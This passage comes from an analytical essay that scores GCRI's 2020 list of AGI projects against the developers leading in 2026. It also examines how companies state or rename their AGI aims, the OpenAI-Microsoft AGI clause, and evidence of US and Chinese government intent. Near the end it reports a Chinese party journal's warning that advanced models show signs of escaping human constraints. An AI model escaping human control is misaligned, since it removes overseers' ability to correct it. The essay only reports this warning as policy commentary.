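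- Twitter used AI mostly to run its own service. Elon Musk bought it in 2022 and merged it into his AI company, xAI, in 2025.

The other three were Intel, Salesforce and Sony. GCRI seems to have been right about the aims of all seven companies at the time, but a company with enough money can decide to pursue AGI in the time it takes to write and publish a survey.

Zhipu is the only developer in the table above that already existed in 2020 but had no project on GCRI's list. It grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019 and did not publish its first GLM language model until 2021, so a search in 2020 might have found little from the company about AGI.

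Other companies were missing from the list because they did not exist yet. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, within months of the survey, and Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and xAI all date from 2023. These omissions were not GCRI's fault, but they were just as inconvenient for anyone who relied on the list. The list did offer an indirect clue about Anthropic because it included OpenAI, and anyone who kept in touch with OpenAI's senior staff would soon have heard that several were leaving to start a rival.

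### What the deep-learning rule did

All seven developers in the table use deep learning. GCRI left out deep-learning groups that had not stated an intention to build AGI, so it excluded most of the field these leaders came from.

This did little harm to the search for future leaders. OpenAI and DeepMind, the two organisations that existed in 2020 and lead today, both stayed on the list because they had declared the aim. Deep learning was the one part of the field where selection depended almost entirely on declared intention, and only a few of its groups passed. Those few included both future leaders, which is probably the best single piece of evidence that intention predicts success, although the exclusion of Google Brain weakens it.

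The rule distorted the survey's picture of the whole field much more. Most of the 72 projects had designs that played no part in the AI development that followed, so the survey gave the alternatives to deep learning far more space than their later influence justified.

Fitzgerald and colleagues based some of their policy advice on the view that anyone with enough talent and "modest computing resources" could develop AGI anywhere in the world. The leading models turned out to need enormous data centres, which few organisations can pay for. This makes the field easier to regulate than a list of 72 projects with leaders in 23 countries suggests. It also makes open-source code less of a problem than Fitzgerald and colleagues feared, because a hobbyist who downloads the code for training a leading model can't afford to run the training.

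The top three developers are all American, which fits GCRI's picture of a field concentrated in the United States and allied countries. That picture fits the wider table less well, because three of its seven developers are Chinese, and none of those three was on the list.

### Scoring the list

The next table sets the 72 projects against the main outcome, a place among the top three developers in November 2026.

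| | Leads in 2026 | Does not lead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the 2020 list | 2 (OpenAI, DeepMind) | 70 | 72 |
| Existed in 2020 but not on the list | 0 | Unknown | Unknown |

Precision is 2/72, or 2.8%. Recall is 2/2, or 100%, among the leaders that existed in 2020, but counting Anthropic lowers it to 2/3, or 67%. Lift is infinite only because no unlisted group succeeded (the zero in the second row).

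Google Brain became half of Google DeepMind, so there is a case for counting it as a third successful project, which would raise the number of unlisted successes from zero to one. Recall would then be 67%, even without counting Anthropic. If there were 928 unlisted groups, as in the earlier imaginary example, lift would fall from infinity to 26. If the only unlisted groups counted were Google Brain and the seven large companies that GCRI searched, one in eight would have succeeded, compared with one listed project in 36. Lift would be about 0.2, meaning that a listed group was much less likely to succeed than an unlisted one. This comparison puts the list at a disadvantage, since it sets 30 very small projects against some of the richest companies in the world. But it would be a fair comparison for a regulator who already knew about those companies and wanted to know what the list added.

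The figures also depend on which outcome we choose. Where the table gives two figures, we counted Facebook as a hit only in the first.

| Outcome | Leaders that existed in 2020 | Of which listed | Recall | Recall including later founders | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top three developers, November 2026 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 67% | 2.8% |
| First place on the Intelligence Index (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None to find | 0% | 0% |
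| First place on GDPx (OpenAI) | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 1.4% |
| Top two developers, 2 September 2026 (Anthropic and Meta) | 1 | 1 or 0 | 100% or 0% | 50% or 0% | 1.4% or 0% |
| All seven developers in the earlier table | 4 | 3 or 2 | 75% or 50% | 43% or 29% | 4.2% or 2.8% |

The September row comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026), which reported that only two Claude models were ahead of Meta's. OpenAI released Astra the next day, and at the end of the month Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) again listed Google as one of the top three laboratories. The order changed repeatedly that autumn.

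A change in the tests can affect the rankings as much as a new model can. In mid-October, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) gave Meta's best model 56 points, three more than GPT-6 Astra. Two weeks later, Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the index, in which Astra scored 57 and no Meta model was in the top five. Someone could therefore make the 2020 list look better or worse by choosing a convenient date.

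The wider outcome is less sensitive to these changes, but its cut-off is arbitrary. Adding Alibaba would bring it to five developers that existed in 2020. The list had three or two of them, so recall would be 60% or 40%. Precision is below 5% under every outcome in the table, because very few of the projects on the list went on to develop leading models.

GCRI's later searches of Crunchbase and GitHub made the survey a better description of the field but found no more future leaders. All the projects added in 2020 were medium-sized or smaller, so the original 2017 list already included both OpenAI and DeepMind. Those were two of its 45 projects, a precision of 4.4%. GCRI was right to exclude the 39 groups that claimed to work on AGI but showed little sign of it. None of them is a leader, and including them would have cut the 2020 list's precision to 1.8%.

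### Size, money and declared intention

Suppose a regulator in 2020 could have chosen one of three groups to watch: all the projects on GCRI's list, only the four largest, or thirteen large technology companies, whether or not they intended to build AGI. Baidu, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Tencent and Uber each had a project on the list. GCRI had searched the other seven companies for one and found none.

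| Groups to watch in 2020 | Number | Leaders in 2026 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole GCRI list | 72 | 2 | 2.8% | 100% |
| Four largest projects on the list | 4 | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| Thirteen large technology companies | 13 | 1 | 7.7% | 50% |

(Recall here covers only the leaders that existed in 2020.)

Both winners were among the four largest of the 72 projects. If size had nothing to do with success, the chance of this would be about one in 430. GCRI's advice to concentrate on the larger projects has therefore held up well, though GCRI also warned that size might be misleading.

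But size in this table already reflects intention, because GCRI counted only staff who worked on AGI. Amazon therefore scored nothing, despite having far more engineers than OpenAI. The third row is closer to a test of size alone, and it leaves out OpenAI, which in 2020 was small and poor for a technology company. Watching rich companies would have missed the organisation that did most to start the present boom, though it would have been a reasonable policy.

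A project's size may also have been as much a result of its early success as a cause of its later success. When GCRI began its main search in June 2020, OpenAI had already announced GPT-3, a language model that could attempt a wide range of tasks from a few examples. Researchers and money were going to OpenAI partly because its approach seemed to be working. A ranking by size from 2016, when OpenAI had just started, would be a harder test of whether size predicts success.

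The order of events is some evidence that the aim itself helped. DeepMind's founders set out in 2010 to build general AI, and Google bought the company four years later. OpenAI announced a similar ambition in 2015 and received its first billion dollars from Microsoft in 2019. Both companies got most of their money after adopting the aim, so the money cannot explain why they adopted it. The aim quite likely attracted the researchers who made the companies worth funding.

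Seventy other projects had the same aim, however, and investors did not give them billions. OpenAI and DeepMind stood out because they combined the aim with strong researchers, deep learning and a backer who could pay for more and more computing. Two cases are too few to show how much each of these contributed. Google Brain had all of them except the declared aim, and it did at least as much for the underlying science.

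Comparing large companies with each other roughly controls for money. One of the six with a project on the list (Google) is now a leader, compared with none of the seven without. If the one leader had been equally likely to be any of the thirteen, it would have had a 46% chance of being among the six. Counting Meta as a second success makes the result two out of six against none out of seven, which would happen by chance 19% of the time. Counting Alibaba as well makes it two out of six against one out of seven, a lift of 2.3. All three results favor declared intention as a predictor, as expected, but they are far too weak to settle the question.

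### How much two successes can prove

Two successes are enough to conclude that the list was better than a random choice from the AI industry. If its 72 groups had been chosen at random from 1,000 AI groups in 2020, the probability of including both future leaders would have been about 0.5%. With only 200 groups to choose from, it would have been 13%, but there were surely well over 200, given that GCRI found deep-learning groups too numerous to survey.

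Two successes are too few to show that recall is high, because a list that caught only half of future leaders would still catch both a quarter of the time. Precision is uncertain too. By the usual statistical standard, two successes in 72 are consistent with a true rate between about 0.3% and 10%, so a regulator might have to watch anywhere from ten to roughly 300 such projects to expect one leader.

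Even these calculations assume that the projects succeeded or failed independently, which they didn't. OpenAI built its models on a method from Google, and DeepMind merged with Google Brain a few months after OpenAI's ChatGPT alarmed their parent company. Both organisations benefited from the same discovery, that larger transformers trained on more text keep getting better. If progress had instead come from simulating the brain, the two winners might have been the two projects in Lausanne, and the list would have had the same score. In that sense the record is closer to one success than two, and it is better evidence of which method worked than of how often people who intend to build AGI go on to do it.

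## When companies overstate, hide or rename their aims

GCRI's 2020 list included OpenAI and DeepMind because both had said they were trying to build AGI. Other groups may claim this aim without pursuing it, pursue it without saying so, or describe it in words that researchers don't think to search for. A list based on stated aims can therefore include groups that aren't trying to build AGI and miss some that are.

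### Claims without visible work

In 2020, 39 groups claimed a focus on AGI but showed little or no work on it. Most were small companies whose Crunchbase or GitHub profiles used words such as "AGI" and "superintelligence". Fitzgerald and colleagues had another 72 projects on their main list, not all of which called their work AGI. So at most 111 groups claimed a focus on AGI, and at least 35% of those showed little or no work on it.

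Some of the 39 may have been telling the truth. A company that mentions AGI on its website and keeps its research private looks the same from outside as one that does no research. Sanctuary AI, a Canadian company, got onto the main list even though it was in "stealth mode", deliberately keeping its work private. A similar company that revealed slightly less could have ended up among the 39.

Regulators have acted against companies that exaggerated their use of AI, but the best-known cases concern existing products, where investigators can compare the claim with what the software does. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 to settle charges from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that they had made false claims about their AI. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app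 Nate, with fraud. Saniger had told investors that AI completed customers' purchases, while prosecutors alleged that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere did it by hand.

A company risks little by saying that it aims to build AGI, partly because the claim is hard to disprove. If the founder of a three-person start-up says he hopes to build it, ten years of failure would not show that he was insincere. American law also protects listed companies from many private lawsuits over statements about their plans, as long as they add suitable warnings.

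### Stealth, secrecy and profit

Companies have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy. Most of the projects that GCRI added in 2020 published no code, and many were private companies that may not have wanted competitors to copy their code. Withholding code makes a project's capacity harder to judge, but the project can still be included in a survey, because a company can announce that it is building AGI without explaining how.

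A company in complete stealth stays off the list, but often only for a while. The six projects that nobody could have found in 2017 all had websites by 2020, presumably because a company eventually wants customers and staff. An annual survey would catch such projects sooner than one done every three years. It would not help with a secret government programme, which may never need a website.

Companies are less open about why they want AGI than about wanting it. Of the 45 corporate projects in 2020, 26 said they wanted to benefit humanity and only three named profit as a goal. Another three rejected profit. If every company except those last three was seeking profit, 58% of all 72 projects had that goal, not the 4% that said so.

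The true figure is probably closer to 58%. Fitzgerald and colleagues allow that a company might sell AGI mainly to fund something else, such as work that benefits humanity, but a company with outside investors usually has to try to make them money. Even a sincere rejection of profit may not last, since a company can be sold. Vicarious, one of the three companies that rejected profit, now belongs to Alphabet, which has no obligation to share the founders' goals. In Naudé and Dimitri's race model, it matters a great deal whether the leader wants profit, and a project's legal form and owners are better evidence of that than its mission statement.

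### Changing names for AGI

"AGI" was a fringe term for years but has become "a rallying cry for leading AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (2025). Several leading developers now prefer other words, which keyword searches for AGI projects may miss. The Motley Fool's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (2026), a study by an investment-advice company, used five search terms: "artificial general intelligence", "AGI", "superintelligence", "superintelligent" and "artificial superintelligence". The next table applies these terms to some developers' own statements.

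| Date | Who | Name for the aim | Would the five terms find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | OpenAI, in its Charter | Artificial general intelligence | Yes |
| June 2024 | Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever | Safe superintelligence | Yes |
| October 2024 | Dario Amodei of Anthropic, in an essay | Powerful AI | Only because Amodei mentions disliking "AGI" |
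| July 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, in an earnings release | Personal superintelligence | Yes |
| November 2025 | Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, in a blog post | Humanist superintelligence | Yes |

Anthropic is the most serious problem for a keyword search, since it had the highest-scoring model in November 2026. Amodei used "powerful AI" to mean a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which most people would call AGI. The search would have missed the essay if he had used the new term without explaining why. The search would also miss "human-level AI", which GCRI accepted as equivalent, and the "General AI Lab" that Horizon Robotics opened in California. A search in English would miss most Chinese statements, whatever terms it used.

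Keyword searches can also produce false positives. Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, uses "AGI" partly to "reject narratives about a race to AGI". He describes the systems Microsoft wants as tending "towards the domain specific". His main example is MAI-DxO, a Microsoft medical system that diagnosed 85% of a set of difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for human doctors. Suleyman calls this progress towards "medical superintelligence", but a system that is superhuman only at diagnosis is narrow AI, like Deep Blue.

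A compiler who read the whole post would still have good reason to list the team. Suleyman also promises a companion that helps people learn, work and manage their lives, which is not a narrow product. He said in an interview for *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) that the team needed a culture focused on "the absolute frontier". Goldman and Kahn called the industry's new interest in superintelligence "better marketing than science", because no such system existed and scientists disagreed about whether current methods could produce one.

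A small change in wording can alter what a company is committed to. Aguirre notes that OpenAI's original mission was "to ensure" that AGI benefits everyone, while later documents say it is to "build" AGI that is safe and benefits everyone. OpenAI could have fulfilled the first mission by helping someone else build AGI safely, as its Charter explicitly allowed, whereas the second states that OpenAI intends to build AGI itself.

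Companies may also drop the term AGI because they think they have achieved it. By late 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that the company knew how to build AGI and was starting to turn to superintelligence. In March 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a podcaster that AGI had already arrived. Kahn (2026) points out in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* that recent research papers disagreed and proposed new ways to measure it. A company that shares Huang's view has no reason to keep saying it intends to build AGI, so a survey that included only companies stating that intention could miss one of the most advanced developers.

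### What companies tell investors

SEC filings seem a promising place to look for declared aims, because a company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors. They include annual and quarterly reports, and the press releases that companies file. The Motley Fool searched filings from January 2023 to 14 October 2026 and counted a term only where a company was discussing its own business, such as its products, spending, contracts or risks. It found 29 companies that used such language, 21 of which had started after June 2025.

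*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) covers more than 7,000 companies that file with the SEC, so the 29 that use AGI language are perhaps 0.4% of them. Mentions of AI in general are far more common in filings. Of the 515 large companies in the S&P 500 and Nasdaq-100 share indexes, 437 mentioned AI in the annual reports they filed in 2026, but only Meta used any of the five AGI terms.

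Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft are among the 515, and each had a laboratory, division or team working towards AGI or superintelligence. A search of 2026 annual reports would therefore have found only one of at least four large companies that had publicly adopted the aim. Filings also leave out most smaller projects, since only 6 of GCRI's 72 projects were in public corporations and a hobby project such as He4o has no shareholders.

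The companies that mention AGI may not be trying to build it. Fourteen of the 29 described it as an opportunity and six as a risk, so at least nine did neither. A maker of cooling equipment might see an opportunity in selling to companies that want to build AGI. A firm that sells tax software might warn investors in a risk disclosure that AGI could make its product worthless. If anything, that warning suggests that the firm expects somebody else to build AGI.

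Companies also have reasons to disclose risks they don't think about much, because a company that warned its investors is in a stronger position in court if something goes wrong. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* reports that the share of companies mentioning AI risk in their filings rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, but many of the warnings were generic or gave few details of what the company was doing about the risk. Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026) reports that large companies increasingly mention AI in the "Risk Factors" section of their annual reports. This growth shows that company lawyers take AI seriously as a source of lawsuits, and it would look much the same if none of the companies wanted to build AGI.

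News announcements have the opposite bias, towards good news. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, examined more than 7,800 filings about AI on Form 8-K, which companies use to report news between their regular reports. About two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive and avoided bad news. Meta filed a release of this type that included Zuckerberg's statement, "I'm excited to build personal superintelligence for everyone in the world". This is a declaration of intention because it names something that Meta means to build. Anyone compiling a survey from filings should look for sentences like this one rather than count mentions.

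### How contracts shape declarations

A company's statements about AGI may also depend on the agreements it has signed. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that when Google bought DeepMind, they agreed that DeepMind would pursue research into general AI. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, by contrast, barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI itself and limited the size of the models it could train. Suleyman learned of these restrictions when he joined Microsoft in March 2024.

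GCRI listed a Microsoft project in 2020, but someone compiling a similar survey in 2024 could easily have concluded that Microsoft had lost interest in AGI. On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a revised agreement that let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners, and nine days later Suleyman announced Microsoft's superintelligence team. Microsoft's interest in AGI clearly predated the revised agreement, so its earlier silence is better evidence of what the contract allowed than of what the company wanted.

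Under the same contract, OpenAI could gain financially by announcing AGI early, and Microsoft could gain by disputing the announcement, because Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces this arrangement back to July 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft.

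The companies needed a clearer test than the definition in OpenAI's Charter. According to a December 2024 news report that Willison quotes, they agreed in 2023 that AGI would exist only when OpenAI had systems able to earn the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This test has little to do with generality. Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024 alone, but its advertising software is not an AGI. A system that could do everything a human can would still fail the test if cheap competitors kept its profits down.

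The table shows how the published terms changed.

| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for AGI | Reportedly, the ability to earn about $100 billion | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent expert panel verifies it | No longer affects payments |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | End at AGI | Last through 2032, but exclusive only until AGI | Last through 2032, not exclusive |
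| OpenAI's share of revenue to Microsoft | Full terms undisclosed | Ends when the panel verifies AGI | Continues through 2030, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Barred | Allowed, with limits on computing power if it uses OpenAI's technology before AGI | No change announced |

The October 2025 revision made it harder for OpenAI to benefit from announcing AGI prematurely, because a panel of outsiders would have to confirm it. But OpenAI still had a financial incentive, since its payments to Microsoft would stop once the panel did so. The next revision largely removed that incentive. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that the payments would continue "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead, which seems right for the payments. In the announcement, Microsoft didn't mention its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods,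 which under the October terms would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first.

These dates affect how to interpret Greg Brockman's remark in September 2026 that he thought AGI was here. A year earlier, sceptics could have pointed out that OpenAI stood to gain from formally announcing AGI. By September 2026, a formal announcement would not have saved OpenAI any payments to Microsoft, although such a remark could still help to sell a new model.

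### One word for different goals

Groups listed as wanting to build AGI may not all want the same thing, because "AGI" can mean a profit target in a contract and human-level ability in a speech. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* warns that this creates an illusion of consensus, in which people assume that everyone who uses the term shares a goal and so never discuss what the goal is or should be. As an example of how much the meaning can vary even within one company, the paper contrasts the reported $100 billion profit test with OpenAI's public definition.

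The paper also explains that a vague public goal benefits developers, because they decide the details of what they build and can pursue their own version of the goal. Outsiders may believe that a system achieves one goal when it achieves another. For instance, a government might support an "AGI" project hoping for better medical research and get a system that is mainly good at writing advertisements.

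One reply is to define AGI better. Some researchers have tried, including Morris and colleagues, who proposed levels of AGI similar to those used for self-driving cars. The paper accepts that such efforts could help but argues that they don't go far enough. People often adopt AGI as a goal because they want a single vision for the whole field, whereas the paper favours many specific goals. It adds that the word now has so much cultural weight that even a careful definition would encourage hype.

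These are good reasons for a scientist not to organise a research programme around AGI, but they are weaker objections to a list of projects. GCRI didn't need the 72 projects on its list to agree on what AGI means. A regulator deciding whom to contact only needs to know that a group is trying to build something very general and capable, and can ask for the specifics later. Similarly, a list of "cancer researchers" is useful to a health ministry even though the people on it study many different diseases.

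The objection is stronger when someone uses the list for more than making contact. In the race models, all the teams want the same prize, so counting groups with different goals together exaggerates the competition. An agreement between companies would also need a precise definition of AGI. Suppose two companies promise not to build AGI before 2030, but one takes it to mean a system that outperforms people at most paid work, and the other a system that matches people at every task. If the first stops when it gets close and the second carries on because its model still can't make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, both could sincerely claim to have kept the promise.

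### Evidence that costs more than a statement

Economists distinguish cheap talk from costly signals, which are actions too expensive for someone who is only pretending. A company can add "AGI" to its website for almost nothing, but few would spend millions of dollars a year hiring twenty specialists to train a large model just to support that claim.

A hypothetical example shows how much such a signal could help. Suppose all 111 groups in the 2020 survey claimed to be working on AGI, but only the 72 on the main list were serious. A group that made the claim would then have a 65% chance of being serious. If 60% of the serious groups and 5% of the others were hiring specialists, a group that was hiring would have a 96% chance of being serious. A group that wasn't hiring would still have a 44% chance, because many serious projects are too small to hire anyone. Hiring is therefore more useful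 for deciding which groups to visit first than for removing groups from the list.

Job advertisements are among the easiest signals to check, and the type of job matters. Microsoft AI lists openings in pre-training, the first and usually most expensive stage of building a large model, when it learns from huge amounts of data. A company that only adapts other developers' models doesn't need pre-training specialists. But advertisements are easy to post, so actual hires are better evidence. Goldman and Kahn report that Suleyman arrived at Microsoft with several researchers from Inflection, his previous AI company, including Karén Simonyan, who became the new team's chief scientist. Microsoft also recruited from Google, DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

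Those hires would have given an observer who followed Microsoft's staff and spending a reason to ask about its aims well before it announced the superintelligence team. Suleyman and Simonyan had joined 20 months earlier, and Microsoft AI had been working on what Suleyman called a "self-sufficiency effort" for about a year before the announcement. But this is only one case, and the same hires would also have made sense for a company that just wanted a better chatbot.

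Spending and computing power are harder to fake than job advertisements, but outsiders often can't see them in enough detail. Suleyman said in his post that a new cluster of advanced chips was running, but he would not tell Goldman and Kahn how many chips the team had. Outsiders usually have to estimate such figures unless a law requires the company to report them.

The computing totals that companies publish can mislead readers about their aims. OpenAI's October 2025 agreement committed it to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI could use some of that computing power to train new models and some to answer ChatGPT users' questions. Microsoft's own data centres also serve thousands of businesses that have nothing to do with AGI. A large computing bill is good evidence that a company could train a leading model. To learn whether it is trying to, an inspector would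 need to know how much of the computing goes into training and what the resulting model is for.

A test based on computing power would also favour projects that rely on scale. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* observes that current AGI efforts depend on scale and that even top universities have a fraction of the computing power of many companies. An academic project such as NARS would score close to zero on spending, although its leader clearly wants to build AGI.

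Publications are better evidence for projects like that. A series of papers on one design for a general intelligence takes years to write, and other researchers can check whether the design exists and what it can do. Publications are less useful for judging companies, which can publish selectively. The same paper warns that developers often post their research online without peer review, which can make a promotional claim look like an established result. Leading companies also leave out details that would help their rivals. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, omitted the model's size and the computing power used to train it, citing competition as one reason.

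A lack of publications is occasionally informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly inferred that the work had become secret. He could infer this because they had published a great deal before. An AI laboratory that suddenly stopped publishing on a promising method might deserve similar scrutiny, but the absence of papers from a new start-up that had never published would reveal very little.

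## Judging whether governments are pursuing AGI

In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues found no public evidence that any military was pursuing AGI "for major strategic purposes". They added that one or more might be doing so anyway, because a military with a serious interest in AGI would probably keep it secret. Their survey did not cover secret programmes.

Fitzgerald and colleagues found some military work but described its applications as largely tactical, meaning they might improve existing forces a little but would not transform warfare. The Cyc project had helped US defence agencies with tasks such as analysing terrorism, and SoarTech, a company spun off from the Soar project, advertised military uses for its software. Two Chinese government projects, both part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had worked with an academy of military medicine.

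In their summary, they concluded more broadly that the absence of large government projects suggested no government was aggressively pursuing AGI for strategic advantage. This is a weaker inference, since a government might pay private companies to do the work, and a survey would then list it under the companies. They had better support for their warning that official enthusiasm for AI need not mean interest in AGI. China had announced a plan to lead the world in AI, and Vladimir Putin had called AI "the future", but both seemed to mean mainly narrow AI.

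### Why a state is harder to read than a company

Companies usually have to reveal their aims sooner or later, but a government can pay for AGI work from a secret budget and prosecute anyone who talks about it. Its public statements may also mislead, because a leader may exaggerate an AI programme to impress voters or deter a rival, or play it down so that the rival relaxes.

It is often unclear whose intention is being judged. In *Artificial General Intelligence: Coordination & Great Powers*, written after a workshop on the subject, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues (2018) warned that Americans often depicted China as "one closed entity pursuing a monolithic AI drive", although many agencies and companies there had their own agendas. A city government may fund an AGI institute to attract jobs, and a professor may work there to understand the mind, but neither shows that the national leadership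 has decided to build AGI.

If a regulator misjudges a company, the usual cost is a wasted visit or a missed start-up. If a government misjudges a rival state, it may change what that state does. Suppose two governments would both prefer to hold back, but neither wants to be the only one that does. Each might value the outcomes as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Our choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
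|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the rival is racing, holding back has an average payoff of 4(1 − p) and racing has an average payoff of 3(1 − p) + p. Holding back is better as long as p is below 50%. If one government believes, because of faulty intelligence, that p is 60%, it starts to race. The other notices and does the same, so each gets 1 instead of 4, and the faulty intelligence then looks correct.

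People who favour racing would object to the table's value of 0 for falling behind. If falling behind would be a catastrophe, worth −5, a government should race as soon as p exceeds one in seven. Much of the American disagreement about China is over this value. The worse someone thinks falling behind would be compared with the race itself, the less evidence of Chinese intent they need to support racing.

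### The call for a Manhattan Project

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) to report on what trade with China means for national security. The commission sent its annual report to Congress on 19 November 2024, according to USCC's *2024 Executive Summary* (2024). USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the report, urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under this proposal, Congress would let the executive branch sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders ahead of others.

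The commissioners had plenty of evidence that China's government wanted to lead in AI. The State Council, China's cabinet, had set that goal for 2030 in a 2017 plan. By one estimate, the state had led more than $150 billion of investment in semiconductors since 2014. Officials aimed to raise the country's total computing power by about half between 2023 and 2025. The commissioners also recalled Project 596, which gave China an atomic bomb in 1964 and showed that the Chinese state could run a crash programme.

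None of this shows a decision to build AGI, since chips and data centres have many other uses. Premier Li Qiang's "AI+" initiative, which the commissioners also cited, was about bringing digital technology into traditional industries. Some of their evidence suggested the opposite. Chinese regulators made companies test whether their models gave politically "safe" answers to at least 20,000 questions. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, complained that China had too many language models and was wasting computing power on them. A government determined to reach AGI first would probably have concentrated it in a few projects.

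One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, nevertheless told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Critics replied that the commission's report, almost 800 pages long, mentioned AGI only where it recommended the American programme. They also objected to its definition, which says that AGI would at least equal humans in every cognitive domain and also that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second description fits superintelligence, so it was unclear what the programme would have to build. The commissioners had also referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed.

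Some critics compared the claim with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians and defence officials warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. The Soviet Union actually had four intercontinental missiles when the United States had dozens. By the time this was known, the warning had helped to justify a large American build-up.

The lack of evidence is the most serious of these objections, because the commissioners had a mandate to look for evidence and strong reason to publish it. It is not decisive, though, since they could not have included secret intelligence in a public report. The muddled product name has little bearing on what China intends. Critics also pointed to the modest economic targets in the 2017 plan, but an old public document is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted after ChatGPT appeared.

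Two commissioners defended the proposal in an interview with Axios (2025), soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many Americans with the quality of its latest model. Michael Kuiken, who had suggested the programme, said the United States should assume "we are going to be surprised" by China's progress. He did not want to wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that China was further ahead than they had thought. Randall Schriver, the vice chair, worried more about American complacency than about a lack of regulation.

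Kuiken's argument rests on how bad it would be for the United States to be caught unprepared, so it doesn't require evidence of what China intends. That also makes it very hard to refute. The United States should race if China appears to be racing, and also if it doesn't, because the United States may have failed to notice. Officials in Beijing could reason the same way about Washington, and they could cite the commission's own recommendation.

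### China's companies, government and researchers

The companies' aims are the easiest to establish. Aguirre's list of developers that intend to build AGI includes Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that AGI was the company's destination. In September 2025 Alibaba's Eddie Wu called AGI a certainty and said the ultimate goal was superintelligence. But these statements do not show that the government had asked for AGI. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Wu had a commercial reason to promote AGI because Alibaba sells cloud computing.

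The government's own statements are harder to interpret. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leaders, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators often render this as "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots. A month later, Beijing's city government published measures to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng* that dealt largely with language models, data and computing power, which supports the second meaning.

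Later policies concentrated on putting AI to use. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. That August, the State Council set targets of 70% adoption of AI agents and devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A government could want both widespread adoption and AGI, but officials could meet these targets without building AGI.

According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers are competing "along other axes of progress", partly because of constraints on the industry and partly because of Beijing's policy focus. Only the policy focus is evidence of what the government wants. The constraints, which include a shortage of advanced chips, limit what companies can do at present, and they might pursue AGI harder if they had more chips.

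Some of the best evidence that the Chinese state wants AGI comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Hannas, Chang and colleagues compiled their 2022 list of about 30 organisations. In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), Hannas, Chang and other colleagues argued that China supports several routes to general AI at once, including brain-inspired designs, while American companies concentrate on language models. They relied on official announcements and on leading Chinese scientists' statements and research. These sources are closer to evidence of intent than a count of data centres is, though scientists who want grants have a reason to describe their work as a route to AGI.

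A researcher's aims can differ from a government's. In March 2023 Zhu Songchun, who runs the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, urged China's national political advisory body to treat AGI as the modern equivalent of "two bombs, one satellite", the effort that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. His appeal shows that an influential scientist wanted a national AGI programme, but it also suggests that China did not have one on that scale, or at least none that he knew of.

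More recently, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" It warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet.

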